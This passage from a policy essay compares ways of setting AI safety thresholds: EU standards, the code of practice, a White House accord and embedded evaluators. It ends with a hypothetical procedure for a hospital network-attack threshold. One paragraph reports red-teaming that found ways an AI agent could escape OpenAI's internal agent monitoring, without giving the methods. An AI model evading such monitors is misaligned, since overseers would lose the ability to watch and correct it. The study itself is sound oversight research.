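The European Union has relied on private standards bodies for a much larger task. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets an official European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. High-risk systems include some that sort job applicants or control medical devices. CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, write the standards through a joint committee set up in 2021.

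CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a broad committee that includes companies, academics, charities and the officially recognised groups that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. Employers generally pay for their own experts' time, and EU law allows public money for the recognised groups. This public funding is a modest version of paying for an opponent, since it supports people who attend meetings but not a tester who could run a disputed experiment.

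#### Three missed years

In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for the standards by April 2025. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026, records that the committee missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, and published its first finished standard, on how companies manage quality, in October 2026. That was forty-one months after the request, and the other standards were still in development.

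Even a finished standard does not take legal effect at once. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies can rely on it only after officials have checked that it matches the Act and listed it in the EU's official journal.

The EU responded to the delay by postponing parts of the law. In June 2026 its Council gave final approval to changes in the Act (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)), which moved the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The Parliament's timeline lists the missing standards as one of the reasons.

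This is the opposite of an interim threshold that errs towards safety. Many of the companies that must obey the standards also help to write them, and they gained more than a year when the standards were late. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose. But the streaming services in Phonorecords III also gained from waiting, and a sensible procedure should not reward companies for a delay they can help cause. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticised the changes from the other direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that by postponing the rules "Brussels only bought (itself) more time".

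#### The cost of hurrying

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to finish their AI standards by the end of 2026. They asked a small group of experts already active on the committee to complete the six most delayed drafts. Each draft still goes to the wider working groups and then to a public consultation. But if the consultation result is favourable, CEN and CENELEC will skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version.

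If a hospital association found during the consultation that a draft let companies test a system on a network with no out-of-date computers, unlike most hospital networks, the standard would still be published with the mistake in it. The American royalty judges lost in court partly because they adopted a structure that nobody had been able to respond to. People can respond to a draft standard, but their comments may have no effect for a year or more. The European trade unions' account in CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* shows that the pressure came from the Commission, which stressed at the committee's meeting that November how urgently it needed the "long-overdue" standards.

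Outsiders have also found it hard to see how the committee works. In January 2025 a group preparing a report on the standards met Commission officials to ask which transparency rules applied and how varied the committee's experts were. The group later complained to the EU's ombudsman, who investigates poor administration. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The Commission has meanwhile proposed a new law covering all European standard-setting, which OpenForum Europe, a technology policy group, welcomed (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026)).

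#### The code for general-purpose models

None of these standards covers the models that the network-attack board would test. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. It points developers to a code of practice instead. It appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the work of drafting the code, and more than a thousand people and organisations took part. The experts began in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about two months late.

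The code was quicker to produce than a standard, but it is weaker. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign when the code came out. A developer that follows it is not presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, which gives the code some force. But its safety chapter leaves each developer to define the capability levels at which its models need stronger safeguards. In the board's terms, one developer might set the level at two successes in ten and another at five, and the Commission would have to argue with each separately.

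### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The commitments are voluntary. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

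No royalty tribunal has worked nearly this fast. The companies will have auditors about three months after signing, while the EU needed more than three years to produce one standard. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so each company will choose its auditor before anyone knows exactly what the auditor must check. An audit takes longer than a month, so this may do little harm if the contracts let auditors adopt the new standards when they come out.

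The larger weakness is that the companies hire their own auditors. If an auditor found that a developer's model had beaten the network test three times, the developer could choose another auditor next year. A voluntary commitment also gives hospitals nothing to enforce in court, and a later president could drop it. Congress could solve some of these problems. The Assembly committee describes a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year. The federal office that issued the licences could also suspend them.

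### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have let outside researchers work within their systems. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

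OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

This kind of access has already produced results. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reports on three weeks of tests by one of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found several ways an AI agent could escape the system that OpenAI used to watch its internal agents. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models. The researchers could examine the system directly, whereas a royalty judge who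 wanted to know how Pandora chose its songs had to rely on what the parties filed.

The comparison with bank examiners has limits. Examiners at large American banks work for the government. The bank pays a compulsory fee but doesn't choose them and cannot send them away. METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them, on terms the two could renegotiate. METR has in the past refused payment from developers for its evaluations, which helps its independence, but other assessors can charge. The Assembly committee reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on a single developer.

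Redactions matter most when they remove the figure that a decision depends on. A hospital would learn little from a report that a model reached the protected database in some of its attempts if the developer had blacked out how many. The public version of the Web IV decision likewise omits the prices in both steering licences. A board could let developers hide how an attack worked but require them to disclose the number of runs and successes. Delays also need a limit, because a report on a model's dangers is far less useful if it appears after customers have had the model for three months.

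### The four arrangements side by side

| | California | European Union | White House accord | Evaluators inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The state approves verifiers, and the developer picks one | National standards bodies send experts; the Commission chose the code's lead drafters | Each company hires its own auditor | The developer invites them |
| Who pays? | The developer | Mostly the experts' employers, with some public money for consumer, union and small-business groups | The companies | METR has refused developers' fees in the past; others can charge |
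| Who may object? | Working groups advise the state; from 2029 anyone can report an auditor's misconduct | Anyone can comment on a draft standard, but late comments may wait for the next version | Outsiders have no legal right to object | Evaluators can publish criticism, subject to redactions |
| How do the rules change? | The state reviews its criteria "regularly" | The committee writes a new version of each standard | The signatories agree new commitments | The parties renegotiate |
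| How long does it take? | Nearly 16 months to the approval rules, 28 to the register | 41 months to the first standard; nine to draft the code | Three months to auditors, four to minimum standards | Three weeks of testing at OpenAI, with the report about three months later |

The two quickest arrangements give outsiders the least say, and the European committee, which hears the most people, is the slowest. Much of the difference in speed comes from the size of the job, since the Europeans are writing rules for many industries and a single test of one company's monitoring is a small task. The music record also gives some hope that a body can be both quick and open, because Canada's Copyright Board needed only two months for the radio tariff once it finally opened the case.

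In every column, the developer or its experts have a large say in who checks the developer or what the check involves. A rural clinic could comment on a European draft or complain about a Californian auditor, but it could not make any of these bodies reconsider a threshold. California may be able to get closest without a new law. The agency could require every verification organisation to run one common network test as a condition of approval, but developers would probably argue that SB 813 gives it no such power.

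### A proposal: one case from request to review

The procedure below is a proposal that no legislature has adopted, and its figures are invented unless the text names a source. It assumes that a legislature has created the network-attack board with permanent members, a levy on developers, its own testers and a separate public advocate. It also assumes that the legislature has ordered safeguards for any model likely to add more than ten successful attacks on hospitals a year. The current threshold is two successes in ten attempts.

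| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | A rural clinic asks the board to lower the threshold to one |
| 31 March | The board's staff set an interim threshold of one |
| 30 April | Developers file their test results and agreements, and the board publishes the plan for a shared experiment |
| May and June | The board's testers run the experiment |
| 31 July | The board publishes a draft decision for three weeks of comments |
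| 30 September | The board decides |
| 31 March 2028 | The first automatic review takes place |

#### The interim threshold

The time limit runs from the day the clinic's letter arrives, so the case cannot sit unopened as Canada's radio tariff did. The clinic writes two pages and needs no lawyer. The staff spend March running the test on models already on the market. If they find that nothing has changed since the last decision, they can reject the request with published reasons, and the clinic can appeal to the board's members.

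In this case the staff find several models that succeed exactly twice, so they lower the threshold. Developers of those models must add identity checks and keep records of suspicious use. The staff do not order a blanket filter, which would also shut out hospitals' own technicians. The interim threshold lasts until the board decides, however late that is, so developers gain nothing by stalling. If the board has not decided by 30 September, developers can ask a court to order a decision.

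#### The funded opponent

The public advocate receives $500,000 from the levy for this case, which pays for two testers and a statistician. The clinic does not have to appear again, and nobody has to argue alone as George Johnson did.

Developers must hand over their own results on similar tests, including the failures, along with any agreement among themselves about the threshold. The advocate's testers can see this material but must keep it confidential. The board publishes the number of runs and successes for each model but withholds any details that would help an attacker.

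#### The shared experiment

Both sides accept the formula for expected attacks, and insurers' records suggest 500 attempts a year. The two sides disagree about the realism factor, which adjusts for real hospitals being harder to break into than the mock network. Developers put it at 0.1, and the advocate puts it at 0.4.

The highest acceptable success rate is the limit of ten attacks divided by 500 attempts and then by the realism factor. The developers' realism factor gives 20 per cent, which would keep the old threshold of two in ten, while the advocate's gives five per cent.

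In Web IV, Pandora and a Sony executive each ran experiments, and the judges had to decide which to believe. Here the two sides help design a single experiment, and the board's testers run it. The testers make 200 attempts with one model on the mock network and 200 on copies of real networks. Half the copies come from hospitals with a security team on watch, which the developers want in the test, and half from clinics without one, which the advocate wants. The advocate and the developers must agree before the first run that this mix matches where attacks happen, and must write down what result would prove them wrong.

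The model succeeds 100 times on the mock network and 20 times on the copies. The realism factor is therefore 0.1 divided by 0.5, or 0.2, and the highest acceptable success rate is 10 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true factor could be between about 0.13 and 0.31, which rules out both sides' opening figures. The board still has to choose a threshold between about 6 and 15 per cent.

Seventeen of the 20 successful attacks are on the unwatched clinics and three are on the watched hospitals. The board should use the combined figure to set the threshold, because the legislature's limit applies to the total number of attacks. But it should also publish the split, which shows that paying someone to watch the clinics' networks might prevent more attacks than any change in the threshold.

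#### The decision and the automatic review

The board's draft sets the threshold at ten successes in 100 attempts. This is the same rate as one in ten, but the longer test gives far fewer wrong results. A model that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts on average would escape safeguards in about 38 per cent of ten-attempt tests, because by chance it would succeed once or not at all. In a 100-attempt test, it would escape less than 1 per cent of the time. At the UK AI Security Institute's price per attempt, the longer test would cost about $17,000.

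During the comment period, the developers point out that two of them need eight weeks to connect their identity checks to foreign customers' records. The board allows the extra time for foreign customers only. A developer that appeals must obey the threshold in the meantime unless a court finds that the threshold is clearly beyond the board's powers.

Every six months the staff put new figures into the same formula and repeat a smaller version of the experiment with a newer model. If insurers are recording 800 attempts a year by March 2028 and the realism factor is still 0.2, the highest acceptable rate falls to 6.25 per cent. The threshold then drops to six in 100 without a new hearing, though developers can still ask for one. The board would have to hold a hearing before relaxing the threshold. The two-cent mechanical royalty lasted for more than six decades partly because nobody had a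 duty to review it.

#### What the procedure would cost

The 400 runs in the shared experiment would cost about $67,000 at the Institute's price. Copying real hospital networks would cost perhaps $2 million for the first case, and the copies would need regular rebuilding. With the advocate's budget and staff time, a case might cost $3 million. An equal share of that would be negligible for a large developer but significant for a start-up, so the levy should rise with revenue.

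Interim thresholds can harm people who have done nothing wrong. If the experiment had supported the developers, honest security professionals would have gone through six months of identity checks for a threshold that the board then reversed. A developer might also lose customers to a foreign rival in that time, without compensation. The unelected staff who set the interim threshold would have great power, and a company could time a request to fall just before a competitor's release. Publishing the evidence for each interim decision would discourage some abuse of the process, but not all.

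Anyone who stole the copies could use them to plan an attack on a real hospital, so the testers would have to keep them offline and destroy them after each case. Many hospitals might still refuse to take part, and the board would then have to guess the realism factor from the few that agreed.

The automatic review would also rely on incomplete data. Insurers see only the attacks that their customers report, so a drop in reporting could look like a drop in attacks. The realism factor may change too, since a real hospital might be hardly more difficult than a mock network for a stronger model. Each review should therefore repeat the experiment as well as update the number of attempts.

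The procedure would matter least for the strongest models, because one like GPT-6.2 Astra would probably exceed any threshold the two sides proposed. The choice between 10 and 20 per cent would mostly affect smaller models, including those that the public can download. For the strongest models, the board would need to run the same kind of case about safeguards, such as whether identity checks stop criminals who use stolen names, and what a developer should do if they don't.
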